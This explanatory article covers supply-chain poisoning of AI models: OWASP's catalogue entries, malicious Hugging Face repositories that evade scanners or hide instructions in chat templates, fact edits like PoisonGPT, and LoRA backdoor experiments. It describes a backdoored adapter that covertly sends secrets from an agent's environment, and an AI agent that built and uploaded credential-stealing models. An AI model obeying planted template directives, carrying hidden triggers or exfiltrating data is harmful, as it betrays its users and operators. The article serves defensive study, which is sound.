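# Supply-chain model poisoning in the OWASP AI Exchange

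## What the OWASP entries say

Supply-chain model poisoning is an attack on people who use AI models that someone else trained. The attacker manipulates a trained model to add unwanted behaviour before the receiver obtains it, and the receiver then uses the model without knowing. The OWASP AI Exchange, an open catalogue of security threats to AI systems and controls (countermeasures) against them, lists the attack as entry 3.1.3. Another OWASP document, the Top 10 for LLM Applications, covers much of the same ground for large language models (LLMs), the kind behind chatbots, under the heading "Supply Chain".

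OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit organisation whose contributors publish free guidance on software security. Rob van der Veer, chief AI officer at the firm Software Improvement Group, founded the Exchange in 2022 as the "AI security and privacy guide", and it took its present name a year later. The Exchange has more than 170 authors, according to OWASP's *AI Security Overview*. The catalogue has grown to 384 pages, according to its home page, OWASP's *AI Exchange*. Contributors have supplied 70 pages of this text to a draft European security standard for the EU AI Act and another 70 to ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard on AI security.

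### Weights, hubs and adapters

A trained language model consists mostly of weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds. Most organisations cannot afford to train a large model from scratch, so they take the weights from a supplier, often through a model hub such as Hugging Face, where anyone can publish and download models. The supplier may be a large company or a stranger with a new account. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, the part of the Exchange that contains entry 3.1.3, points out that the supplier may also be another department of the same organisation.

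People also share models in pieces. Someone who wants to specialise a model, for legal questions say, can leave its weights alone and train a small file of changes to add on top. Such a file is an adapter, and the usual technique for making one is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Language models keep their weights in large tables, or matrices. A matrix W with 4096 rows and 4096 columns holds 16,777,216 numbers. LoRA does not store a separate change for each of them. It stores two thin matrices, B with 4096 rows and 8 columns and A with 8 rows and 4096 columns, and computes the change by multiplying them:

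W′ = W + BA

Implementations usually also multiply BA by a constant. The adapter's rank is 8, so B and A together hold 2 × 4096 × 8 = 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the original. At two bytes per number, that is roughly 131 kilobytes instead of 34 megabytes, with the same saving for every matrix of that size that the adapter modifies. This small size makes adapters easy to publish, download and swap.

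A small adapter file can still shift all sixteen million weights, because the product BA is a full 4096 by 4096 matrix. The low rank limits the patterns these shifts can follow, but a harmful pattern may well fit within that limit. OWASP counts LoRA modules as a form in which suppliers deliver models, so the entry covers manipulated adapters.

### Entry 3.1.3 and its neighbours

The Exchange defines supply-chain model poisoning as an attack in which someone manipulates a third party's trained model, and someone else then obtains it and "unknowingly" uses it or trains it further while it still has the unwanted behaviour. The manipulation can happen at the source or in transit. The attacker can manipulate the training data or change the model's parameters (weights) directly.

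If the receiver trains the model further, OWASP calls this a transfer learning attack, after the practice of reusing a model trained for one task as the starting point for another. This variant is harder for the attacker because the unwanted behaviour has to survive the changes that further training makes to the weights. It may often not survive, since OWASP recommends elsewhere on the same page fine-tuning on clean data as a way to overwrite malicious patterns in a model. The outcome depends on how firmly the attacker planted the behaviour and on what the receiver trains the model to do.

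OWASP groups entry 3.1.3 with two other entries under the term "broad model poisoning". Data poisoning (3.1.1) means manipulating the data that a model learns from. Direct development-time model poisoning (3.1.2) means manipulating the model's parameters, or the code, configuration and libraries used to make the model.

These categories overlap because data poisoning and direct poisoning differ in what the attacker changes, while supply-chain model poisoning depends on whether the victim got the model from someone else. Suppose an attacker slips bad examples into a supplier's training set, and the supplier trains a model on them and publishes it. The supplier has suffered data poisoning, and anyone who downloads the model has suffered supply-chain model poisoning. OWASP lists this case under data poisoning too. The double entry is defensible because the supplier and the receiver have different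 defenses. The supplier could have guarded the training data, but the receiver had no access to the data or the parameters when the attacker changed them. The receiver can only choose suppliers carefully, examine or retrain the model, and limit the damage a bad output can do.

How much an examination can find depends on what the attacker planted. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that only a particular input, the trigger, sets off. OWASP's example is a fraud detector that approves any transaction for one specific amount. Sabotage worsens the model's results on regular inputs.

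OWASP illustrates the difference with the camera system of an autonomous missile. An attacker breaks into the training database and adds pictures of houses labelled as fighter planes. A good test set would probably expose this, because it would contain houses. The attacker could instead mislabel only houses with white crosses on their doors. No ordinary test set contains such houses, so the system passes, and the attacker paints the crosses later. OWASP adds that a model has no code that a reviewer could search for the backdoor, and that people can't interpret its parameters by looking at them.

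The Exchange draws this contrast under data poisoning, but it applies equally to a model whose weights someone edited by hand. A model that gives a false answer to one ordinary question, which the PoisonGPT demonstration showed was possible, falls between the two cases. It has no secret trigger, so a user could come across the fault at any time, but a tester who never asks that question will miss it, just as they would miss the white crosses.

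### The supply-chain entry in the LLM Top 10

The Top 10 for LLM Applications comes from a sister project, the OWASP GenAI Security Project. OWASP describes it as a deliberately incomplete list meant to raise awareness quickly, whereas the Exchange aims to cover every threat to every kind of AI. Although the Top 10 is shorter, it covers supply chains more broadly.

OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* covers almost anything that an LLM application gets from outside, including ordinary software dependencies. Attackers once used PyPI, the public registry of Python packages, to get model developers to download a compromised component of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. The entry also covers model merging, which combines the weights of several models into one and which OWASP warns can bypass reviews. It includes services that convert models between file formats, because the security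 company HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could use one to tamper with models. It also includes models that run on phones, where an attacker takes an app apart, replaces its model and repackages it. OWASP cites an attack of this type that affected 116 apps on Google Play, including some used to recognise cash or authenticate faces.

Some items don't require an attacker. A company can carelessly breach a dataset's licence, go on using a model that nobody maintains, or find that a supplier's new terms allow training on its customers' data. Entry 3.1.3 doesn't cover these cases because it begins with an attacker manipulating a model.

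The Top 10 has a separate entry for "Data and Model Poisoning". OWASP acknowledges that some risks appear in both this entry and the supply-chain entry, and says that the supply-chain entry focuses on "the supply-chain aspect". In practice, the supply-chain entry covers where a component came from and whether the receiver can trust it, while the poisoning entry covers how manipulated data puts backdoors or biases into a model. A backdoored model on a hub belongs under both. The supply-chain scenarios even include a poisoned public dataset.

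OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its Top 10 for LLM applications on 3 August 2026. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, written in partnership with the GenAI project, the supply-chain entry extends to third-party models, training data, adapters and model artifacts, which attackers could poison, tamper with or replace. The security company Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) notes that this entry now includes "artifact-trust failure" and that the poisoning entry now also covers the subversion of fine-tuning.

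### A number that moves

Each edition ranks its risks afresh and numbers them by rank, so the supply-chain entry has had three numbers in three editions. It began in 2023 as OWASP's *LLM05*, "Supply Chain Vulnerabilities", rose to LLM03 in the 2025 list and fell to LLM04 in the 2026 list. Other risks have moved into the places it left:

| Number | 2023 list | 2025 list | 2026 list |
|---|---|---|---|
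| LLM03 | Training Data Poisoning | **Supply Chain** | Excessive Agency |
| LLM04 | Model Denial of Service | Data and Model Poisoning | **Supply Chain** |
| LLM05 | **Supply Chain Vulnerabilities** | Improper Output Handling | Data and Model Poisoning |

"LLM04" is ambiguous without a year, because it means supply chain in the 2026 list but meant data and model poisoning in the 2025 list, and readers are likely to confuse the two topics. The Exchange uses the 2026 numbers, but entry 3.1.3 refers to "LLM 04: Supply Chain" without a year. Eric (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, a post on a Taiwanese IT site, recorded that the project's landing page on OWASP's own site still showed the 2025 list on 12 August, nine days after the new edition came out.

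The 2026 ranking also uses a new method. Earlier editions relied only on practitioners' judgement. This time, the team collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, according to the security company ReversingLabs, whose report draws partly on the project's co-chair, Steve Wilson. The team built classifiers to sort the records by risk, and 6,639 (86%) had enough detail to be sorted. The community vote counted for three quarters of the final ranking and the incident data for one quarter. The project leaders kept the data's share low so that one noisy year could not overturn the practitioners' view.

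The vote and the data differed widely on some entries. Invicti reports that prompt injection (smuggling instructions into the text that a model reads) would have dropped out of the top ten based on incident data alone, but it stayed first. OWASP attributes the low count to security teams' efforts to stop such attacks.

Supply chain fell from third to fourth place because excessive agency, the risk of giving a model more power to act than it needs, rose from sixth to third. The same change moved data and model poisoning from fourth to fifth. The fall therefore doesn't show that supply-chain attacks have become rarer. Incident data is also a poor measure of backdoors in particular. A vulnerable software library gets a public record when somebody finds the flaw, but a backdoor that nobody has noticed leaves no record. Although the ranking is decent evidence of what practitioners worry about,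 it only weakly indicates how many poisoned models are in circulation.

### Code that runs and behaviour that changes

A downloaded model can attack the receiver's computer or give the receiver bad answers. Both are supply-chain attacks, but they have little in common technically.

Attacks on the computer exploit model files that can contain executable code. Pickle, a Python file format long used for weights, can run code when a file is loaded. If an attacker hides commands in a pickle file, they run on the receiver's machine with the same access as the program that opened the file. Like other malware, they can steal passwords or open a connection to the attacker. The model itself may still answer every question correctly. Security companies have found Hugging Face repositories that contain malicious files of this kind.

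Altered weights change a model's output, which might become a false statement or an approval for a fraudulent payment. The weights are numbers in a calculation, so they cannot open a file or contact a server themselves, and they have no effect until someone runs the model. The harm depends on what the receiver does with the output, and it can be considerable where the model controls software tools and acts on its own answers.

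OWASP's texts conflate these. In entry 3.1.2, OWASP counts the injection of malware into a model as model poisoning, along with "deserialization attacks", which happen when a program turns a stored file, such as a pickle file, back into working objects. Yet it defines the whole group as manipulation meant to alter the model's behaviour, and a file that steals passwords but leaves the model alone does not fit that definition. Entry 3.1.3 names only data poisoning and changes to the parameters as methods, so malware in a supplied model file is arguably not model poisoning under that entry.

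The Top 10 has the same problem. In one of its 2025 scenarios, a compromised model "introduces malicious code, causing biased outputs in certain contexts". In another, a tampered LoRA adapter contains malicious code that activates while the model is running and lets the attacker manipulate its outputs. But the adapter's matrices B and A contain no code. For the scenario to work as written, the adapter would have to come in a format that can run code, or with a program alongside it, and OWASP mentions neither.

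"Poisoning" can reasonably be used broadly, to cover both kinds of attack, because the receiver makes one decision, whether to trust this file from this supplier, and a wrong decision can let in either kind. An attacker can also combine them. OWASP gives the hypothetical example of a fake copy of WizardLM, a language model its makers withdrew, that contains both malware and backdoors. Code that runs when a model loads could also rewrite the model's weights. Some components allow both attacks at once. For example, the "lambda layers" that OWASP mentions in entry 3.1.2 are steps in a model's calculation that consist of arbitrary code, so a malicious one can both distort the output and run commands.

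The narrow use is still better for choosing defences and interpreting statistics. Safetensors, a file format that stores only data, stops code from running on load but preserves any backdoor in the weights. Fine-tuning may weaken a backdoor, but malicious code in a pickle file runs when the model is loaded, before fine-tuning can begin. The broad use can also inflate counts. If every model file containing malware is a "poisoned model", a hub where scanners find a hundred such files appears to hold a hundred models with corrupted behaviour, when it may hold none.

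## Malicious model repositories on Hugging Face

In *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, published in February 2024, the security company JFrog counted around 100 models on the hub with harmful payloads (the code that does the damage). JFrog also noted that most "malicious" payloads there were attempts by researchers and bug-bounty hunters to show that code would run.

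### nullifAI

A year later, on 6 February 2025, ReversingLabs described two more repositories, whose files had got past the hub's malware scanner. The company called the evasion technique nullifAI.

Loading a pickle file can run code because the file is a list of instructions for rebuilding Python objects, such as a model's tables of weights, and Python carries out each instruction as it reads it. Some objects are too complicated to store as plain values, so the file can specify a function for Python to call and the inputs to give it. A legitimate file might use this to rebuild a table with a given shape. An attacker can instead specify a function that runs operating system commands, and Python will call it without checking whether it is related to the model.

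Both nullifAI models were in PyTorch's file format, which is essentially a compressed pickle file. The harmful instructions came first and opened a connection from the victim's computer to a fixed internet address, letting whoever controlled that address run commands on the computer.

The hub's scanner, Picklescan, looks for calls to functions on a list of dangerous ones. One likely reason it missed these files, according to ReversingLabs, is that the attacker compressed them with 7z instead of PyTorch's usual ZIP, which probably kept Picklescan from looking inside. PyTorch's standard loading function couldn't open the files either, so a victim would have had to unpack them some other way first.

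The pickle data inside was also broken, because the instructions became invalid shortly after the harmful part. To test whether this mattered, the researchers made a harmless pickle file that wrote some text to disk when loaded, and Picklescan correctly warned about it. They then inserted one stray instruction just before the end. Picklescan now reported an error but no dangerous function, because it checked that a file was valid before scanning it. Python doesn't check this first, so it ran the instructions in order and wrote the text to disk before failing at the stray instruction.

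The two nullifAI repositories probably reached no one. The attacker did not imitate a popular model, and one repository's name consisted almost entirely of zeros. ReversingLabs thought they looked more like a proof of concept. The other repository's name, glockr1/ballr7, resembles baller423/goober2 and star23/baller13. JFrog had found the same type of payload in those two repositories and suspected that their authors were researchers. The similar names are weak evidence of a common author, but they are consistent with nullifAI being a test.

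ReversingLabs found the files because its own scanner flags model files that can start new processes. The company told Hugging Face on 20 January 2025, and Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and changed Picklescan to catch threats in broken files. The case is good evidence of a gap in Picklescan, but ReversingLabs gave no download count and named no victim, so it is not evidence that anyone was infected.

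### Open-OSS/privacy-filter

HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes an imitation of Privacy Filter, an OpenAI release. The attacker copied OpenAI's model card (the page that describes a model) almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's PDF. The one difference was that the copy told users to download the repository and run a script, so the attack needed no tricks with file formats.

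The script began with decoy code, including a dummy model and fake training output, to resemble an ordinary loader. A function whose name suggested an integrity check then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it without showing the user. Hosting the command there let the attacker switch to different malware without changing the repository. On Windows, the command started a series of downloads that ended with a program that stole browser passwords and cookies, Discord credentials and cryptocurrency wallets, and took screenshots. On Linux and macOS, the script failed silently.

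The attack used ordinary malware, with a well-known company's model as bait, and whoever made it may not specialise in AI. It did not involve the weights, and the script would have worked beside any model or none. HiddenLayer suspects a broader campaign against open-source projects because one of the domains involved had also served malware linked to a fake package on npm, the public registry for JavaScript software.

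HiddenLayer identified the malicious code on 7 May 2026 and reported it to Hugging Face, which took the repository down. By then the repository had reached the top of the hub's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated".

The evidence that the likes were faked is strong. Of the 667 accounts, 504 had names made of a first name, a last name and some digits, and another 153 combined an adjective, a noun and digits, leaving ten that fit neither pattern. The evidence about the downloads is more indirect. A repository from an unknown account received 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, or nearly four every second. An attacker who faked the likes also had the same reason to fake the downloads, since both make a repository look popular, and people tend to take popularity as a sign that somebody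 else has checked it.

The download count would be a poor estimate of victims even if every download were genuine, because the malware worked only when somebody ran the script on a Windows machine. The number of victims could be anything from a handful to many thousands. The attacker had also tried this before. HiddenLayer found six more repositories with nearly the same script, which an account called anthfu had uploaded on 24 April. Their names borrowed from well-known model families such as DeepSeek and Qwen.

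### How a chat template changes a model's behaviour

In November 2026, attackers on Hugging Face used the chat template, a small program that comes with the model, to affect the model's output.

Many people who run language models on their own machines use GGUF, a format that packs everything a model needs into one file. The file contains, in order, a header, a table of settings, a table listing where each block of weights (a tensor) is stored, and the weights themselves. The companies that train models usually release them at full precision, and volunteers convert them to GGUF and compress them by storing each weight in fewer bits. Users of local models are therefore used to getting them from strangers. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had more than 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories in April 2026.

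The chat template is one of the settings. A language model reads a single stretch of text and has no built-in way to tell who is speaking, so the template converts the conversation into that text before every reply. When a user types "What is a mortgage?", the template puts one marker before the question to open the user's turn, another after it to close the turn, and a third to show where the model's answer should begin. If the application's operator has written standing instructions, called a system message, the template usually puts them at the top.

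Most templates use Jinja2, a language with conditions and loops, because they also have to deal with things like images and calls to software tools. An attacker can use a condition to add text whenever the user's message contains a particular phrase. Fogel and colleagues treat a downloaded model as a pair (θ, T), where θ stands for the weights and T for the template. Given a conversation m, the model reads the text T(m). The attacker leaves θ alone and replaces T with T′:

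T′(m) = π followed by T(m), if the user's latest message contains τ

T′(m) = T(m), otherwise

Here τ is the trigger and π is the attacker's instruction, which comes first, before the operator's system message. In the example, τ might be "What is" and π might be an instruction to recommend a certain lender.

An attacker can change a model's output by changing the text it reads, without altering its weights. Comparing the weights with the original's would find no difference, and the user sees only the question and the answer. The model is working as its makers intended, since they trained it to obey instructions in that part of its input. Fogel and colleagues point out that training a model to follow instructions better may therefore make it easier to exploit in this way.

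A template is a program, so it can also harm the computer directly. A flaw in llama-cpp-python, a tool for running GGUF models, once allowed templates to run arbitrary commands. Developers can prevent this by running templates in a restricted environment, but a template can still add an instruction to the conversation because templates are designed to add text.

A manipulated template fits the wording of OWASP's entry 3.1.3 only loosely, because it is neither training data nor a parameter.

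### Mir2k and timdedid

The first reported attacks of this kind outside a laboratory were made public on 27 November 2026. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes five malicious GGUF repositories from two accounts, Mir2k and timdedid. Düzgün, who publishes as Malspark, found them in a scan of the hub on 26 November.

Mir2k created 14 repositories on 22 November, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). Twelve were empty and were named after models people were expecting, such as Qwen4-27B, perhaps so that the account could fill them when interest was highest. The other two offered "uncensored" models, which are modified so that they no longer refuse requests. There is a large market for these, with more than 6,500 on the hub in July, according to Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to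 be hosting a load of models* (2026). They make good bait because they often don't come from the original developer, so users have to trust whoever modified them.

Both Mir2k files had a Windows program stored after the weights. Software that runs GGUF models reads only the parts of the file that the header points to, so it never reads the program. The model loads and answers normally, without a warning. In one file, the attacker had added about half a megabyte of filler after the program, which would defeat a scanner that checked only the last few kilobytes. In the other, the attacker had compressed the program so that it no longer looked like one.

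Mir2k uploaded the files on 22 and 24 November with clean templates, so the programs hidden in them were harmless at first. According to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026), the account replaced both templates on 26 November and again about nine hours later. The new templates instructed the model to begin every answer with a command for the user to run. Running the command extracted the hidden program from the model file and started it. The program gave the attacker remote control of the machine, stole browser passwords, recorded keystrokes and webcam images, and mined cryptocurrency when the computer was idle. Because of the delay, a person who inspected a template on the day it was uploaded would have found nothing wrong.

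Mir2k's attack needs both the template and the malware that arrives in the same file. The template changes the model's output to get a person to run the malware. Unlike with a malicious pickle file, loading the model is not enough. This reliance on a person is the attack's weak point, because a command at the top of every answer, including answers about cooking, ought to look strange. But someone who had asked for help with Windows might well run it.

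The timdedid models targeted coding agents (programs that let a model carry out tasks on a computer) instead of people. The account published three identical copies of a small model, Qwen3 1.7B, and advertised them to people interested in security. If the user's latest message contained the words "What is", the template inserted a fake system directive for any coding agent to download a script and run it in a hidden window. Düzgün could not recover the script, so nobody has reported what it would have done.

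"What is" is an odd trigger because it's so common. The directive would appear in a large share of ordinary conversations, which gives the attack many chances but also makes it easier to discover by accident. In a plain chat window, the directive can't do anything because the model has no tool for running scripts. With an agent, the outcome depends on whether the model follows the directive and whether the user lets the agent run commands without approval.

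### The laboratory precedent

Fogel and colleagues had already tested how readily models follow such templates. In July 2025, Pillar Security, the company where Fogel works, had described hidden instructions in GGUF templates. In a February 2026 study, the researchers measured the effect on eighteen models from seven families, using four inference engines (the programs that load a model and produce its answers). They added fewer than ten lines to each template, which can be hundreds of lines long, and compared the models' behaviour with and without the trigger.

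In one test, the hidden instruction was to give wrong but plausible answers, and the models' average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% when the trigger was present. In another, the instruction was to include a web address chosen by the attacker, sometimes in a hidden or encoded form, and the models did so more than 80% of the time. The researchers could measure no loss of quality when the trigger was absent.

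The team then tried templates that misdirect agents, much as timdedid's did. Across 3,868 test episodes from two standard benchmarks, the templates hijacked the agents' tool use when the trigger appeared and did nothing otherwise. They also got past every defence against injected instructions in the benchmarks. Those defences are built to catch hostile text in a user's message or a retrieved document, but the template puts its instruction in the position reserved for the operator. In demonstrations with two real agent programs, BrowserUse and OpenHands, the team got agents to leak credentials and to plant malicious code in software the agents were writing.

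These results suggest that timdedid's plan could have worked, but they don't show how often. The averages cover many models, and one as small as Qwen3 1.7B may be worse at carrying out multi-step instructions. The study also tested templates that make a model give false answers, an attack not found in any of the five repositories. Mir2k and timdedid both used the template as a way to run code on the victim's machine. A template that only made a model give false answers would need no hidden program or suspicious download, so it would leave fewer traces for someone like Düzgün to find.

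### Counting downloads and repositories

Düzgün refers to more than 2,400 victims in the headline, but the figure is based on 2,428 downloads as of 27 November, which the article describes as "downloads, not people". The two Mir2k models account for 1,946 of them and the three timdedid copies for 482. One person can download a file several times, and some downloads probably came from researchers or automated copying. Anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November received the hidden program but not the template with the instructions to run it. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the number of infected machines is unknown.

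The download count rose from 1,502 on the day of the scan to 2,807 on 28 November, according to a check cited by Faisal. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but the German site KIberblick found a copy of the timdedid model still available from Ollama, another source of local models, with 173 downloads. It confirmed the match by comparing the file's digital fingerprint with the one in Düzgün's report. Düzgün treats the download count as an upper limit on the number of people affected, but it can't be a strict limit when copies circulate elsewhere.

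Düzgün scanned 3,273,389 public repositories and found five malicious ones. Only 226,310 of the scanned repositories held GGUF files, so dividing five by the full total would understate how common malicious repositories were among those the scan could check. According to Local Model Watch's *Hugging FaceのGGUFモデルにマルウェア、テンプレート改ざんの手口* (2026), the scan read the headers and ends of GGUF files without downloading them whole, and analysed 572,184 chat templates without running them. Düzgün then checked the suspicious results by hand and excluded research samples and security tests.

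One researcher, on one day, found two particular tricks in GGUF repositories at a rate of about one in 45,000 (five in 226,310). Reading a file's header and end cannot reveal a backdoor in the weights, which lie between them, and a check of templates would not have caught the script in Open-OSS/privacy-filter. The rate is best taken as a minimum for attacks of this type, and the scan cannot be used to estimate how common malicious models are in general.

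A scan also misses repositories that have already been taken down. Two days earlier, on 24 November, JFrog had found a new account publishing models that stole credentials, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, so they were offline before Düzgün's scan began.

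JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested these models. The first was presented as a version of Meta's Llama, but instead of weights it contained code that stole passwords and keys. The code ran if a user allowed the model to load its own Python files, and it sent what it found to a Hugging Face repository. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tried the model on its own machine and so published its own access key and database password. Five hours later the account released a second model, also without weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning. JFrog found no sign of a real victim and could not identify the person directing the agent.

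## Altered weights and adapters

The best-known language model with deliberately altered weights is PoisonGPT. In 2023, Huynh and Hardouin, two employees of the company Mithril Security, changed one fact in GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. When a user asks who first set foot on the moon, the altered model answers Yuri Gagarin. They then uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", leaving out an "h", as they explain in *PoisonGPT*.

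PoisonGPT was a demonstration, though OWASP lists it as "an actual attack" that bypassed Hugging Face's safety features. Huynh and Hardouin call their article "purely educational" and don't describe bypassing any safety feature in it. They only imagine that Hugging Face might test models before accepting them, and argue that such tests would fail. According to the AI Incident Database, the model's page warned that it was not the real EleutherAI and was for research only, but didn't mention the false fact. Mithril was also about to launch a product for proving where a model came from, so it had a commercial reason to publicise the problem.

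To support their argument about tests, Huynh and Hardouin ran the original and altered models on ToxiGen, a benchmark of toxic language, and found that their accuracy differed by only 0.1%. This is weak evidence, because there is no reason for a toxicity benchmark to include questions about the moon landing, and it would probably miss a much clumsier edit too. The editing method gives a better reason to expect ordinary tests to miss the change.

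### How ROME edits a fact

Mithril used Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. To find where a model stores facts, they scrambled its internal representation of a subject, such as the Space Needle, so that the model no longer gave the right city. They then restored parts of the calculation to see which ones brought back the answer. Restoring certain middle layers had the most effect, at the point where the model processes the last piece of the subject's name.

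Each of these layers contains a matrix W that works roughly like a lookup table. An input vector k represents the subject, and the output Wk carries what the model recalls about it. To change a fact, the editor picks a new output v and alters W so that k leads to v. In the simplest case, the formula is:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

The term v − Wk is the difference between the output the editor wants and the matrix's current output. For the input k, the formula adds this difference, so the output becomes v. It adds nothing for an input at right angles to k.

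Suppose W is the 2 by 2 identity matrix, which returns every input unchanged, and the editor wants k = (1, 0) to produce v = (0, 1). The gap is (−1, 1), and the new matrix W′ has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). It sends (1, 0) to (0, 1) and still leaves (0, 1) unchanged. An input that overlaps slightly with k changes slightly, so (0.1, 1) becomes (0, 1.1).

A test question therefore exposes the edit only if it produces an internal vector that overlaps substantially with k. Questions about other subjects mostly behave like the input (0, 1). Even if a benchmark includes a question about the moon landing, the change might be hard to notice in the average score, since one extra wrong answer in 1,000 lowers it by only 0.1 percentage points.

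The full method further limits side effects by replacing kᵀ with (C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where C summarises the layer's inputs when the model processes a sample of Wikipedia. The edit then disturbs common inputs less. The editor computes k by averaging over several short texts that end with the subject, and finds v by searching for an output that makes the model give the new answer. In a test of 10,000 facts on GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues got the new answer 99.8% of the time.

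A ROME edit has the same form as a LoRA adapter of rank 1, with v − Wk as B and kᵀ/(kᵀk) as A in the simplest case. Someone who has the original weights can find the edit by subtracting them from the altered weights. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how the edit's rank-one structure may also help identify the altered layer.

Direct editing may work less well on newer models. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, tested BadEdit, a related method that plants a backdoor by editing two layers. Its inventors had reported near-perfect success on GPT-2. On three recent models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, each tested on two classification tasks, it succeeded 40% of the time at best and had little or no effect in three of the six cases, possibly because later layers dilute the change. BadEdit plants triggers, whereas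 PoisonGPT rewrites facts, so this doesn't directly test whether PoisonGPT would work today. An attacker can also avoid the problem by training the behaviour in.

### Backdoors in LoRA adapters

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained adapters for a security filter that labels each incoming prompt as an injection attack or benign. The clean training set had 546 examples. Lelle copied some of the injection prompts, put the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" (a reference to an internet standards document) in front of each copy, and added the copies to the training set labelled as benign. Anyone who knew the phrase could then get an attack past the filter.

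The main experiments used Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open model, with adapters of rank 16. Lelle repeated some of them on the larger Qwen 2.5 7B. The percentages below are the share of injection prompts that got through when the trigger was present:

| Poisoned examples added | Relative to clean set | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9% | 0% (one run) | 26% |
| 10 | 1.8% | 2% (one run) | 85% |
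| 15 | 2.7% | 31% | 96% |
| 20 | 3.7% | 73% | 100% (one run) |
| 25 | 4.6% | 100% (one run) | 100% (one run) |

The other figures are averages of three runs. The smallest number of examples that gave a success rate above 90%, with little variation between runs, was 23 on the 1.5B model (4.2%) and 15 on the 7B model (2.7%), so the larger model was easier to backdoor. Accuracy on prompts without the trigger stayed around 95% or higher, so the usual test of a classifier would not reveal the backdoor.

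Below those thresholds, results depended heavily on chance, because each run drew different examples to poison and started from different random values. With five poisoned examples, the three 7B runs ranged from 3% to 58%. On the 1.5B model, 22 examples did worse on average than 21. This variation makes the attack harder to study but does little to protect receivers, because an attacker can train several adapters and publish the best one.

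Results also varied with the adapter rank, model and trigger. With 25 poisoned examples, rank-8 adapters on the 1.5B model reached 53%, while rank-32 adapters reached 100%. On Llama 3.2 1B, from a different model family, three runs reached 30%, 90% and 97%. A longer trigger made of more common words, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", averaged 79% on the 1.5B Qwen model.

Lelle also tried inputs that resembled the trigger. The 1.5B Qwen model had mostly learned to react to "RFC". With 50 poisoned examples, references to other RFCs worked 96% of the time, but similar citations of other standards, such as ISO 27001, worked only 17% of the time. Llama had learned to react to the first word. Almost any phrase that began with lowercase "per" worked, including the nonsense phrase "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", which worked 85% to 90% of the time in the two successful runs.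 Nobody knows why the two models learned different parts of the trigger. Only close variants of the longer trigger worked.

This matters for detection by probing, where the receiver prepends each phrase from a list of candidates to known attacks and checks whether any phrase makes the filter label them "benign". Lelle tested this on 30 poisoned and 4 clean adapters for the 1.5B Qwen model. When the list contained other RFC references, probing caught all 30 without a false alarm, even if the exact trigger was missing. Without any RFC references, it caught 25 or 26, depending on the measure. Probing did worst on the longer trigger. When the list contained nothing like that trigger, one measure did not separate poisoned adapters from clean ones, and another clearly flagged two out of three.

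These results are good, but the task is narrow. An attacker's goal is obvious when a filter has only two possible answers, whereas someone testing a general chatbot would have to guess both the trigger and the bad behaviour. Four clean adapters are also too few to establish the method's false alarm rate.

A receiver can scan an adapter's weights without guessing the trigger. Lelle measured the size of the change BA in each of the 196 matrices that the adapter modified, then calculated how much those sizes varied across the adapter. On the 1.5B model, the variation was higher for every poisoned adapter than for any clean one. The measure was nearly useless on the 7B model, where a randomly chosen poisoned adapter scored higher than a clean one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The random starting values affected the score more than the poison did. Even on the 1.5B model,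 the threshold for rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32, so a receiver would need trusted adapters for the same base model and rank to compare against.

A receiver may also get a backdoor by combining adapters. Li and colleagues reproduced an attack in which a malicious adapter modifies only the feed-forward layers (the kind that ROME edits), while a useful adapter modifies only the attention layers, which move information between words. Because the adapters modify different layers, adding them together preserves the effects of both. On Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the refusal rate on 99 requests designed to defeat the model's safety training fell from about 98% to about 10%, while accuracy on the useful task dropped by only about one percentage point. They also tried the attack on a Llama model, but it refused almost nothing to begin with, so that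 test provides little evidence about the attack.

### A model that leaks data

Altered behaviour can do harm more directly in an agent, which runs the commands its model writes. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski, October 2026) showed how an attacker could exploit this through the weights alone. The researchers, from JFrog, trained a LoRA adapter for Qwen3-8B. If the adapted model could run commands, it covertly sent a secret from its environment to an outside server at the start of a conversation, then answered the user normally.

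The adapter contained only numbers, so it could come in a safetensors file and would be safe to load. The agent program supplied the ability to run commands. The attackers behind the timdedid repositories had tried something similar with a chat template, but in this case inspecting the template would reveal nothing. The model also behaved normally when it had no command tool, so a receiver who tested it in an ordinary chat window would see no sign of the problem. With the command tool, it sent the secret in all 20 trials in which the instructions forbade it.

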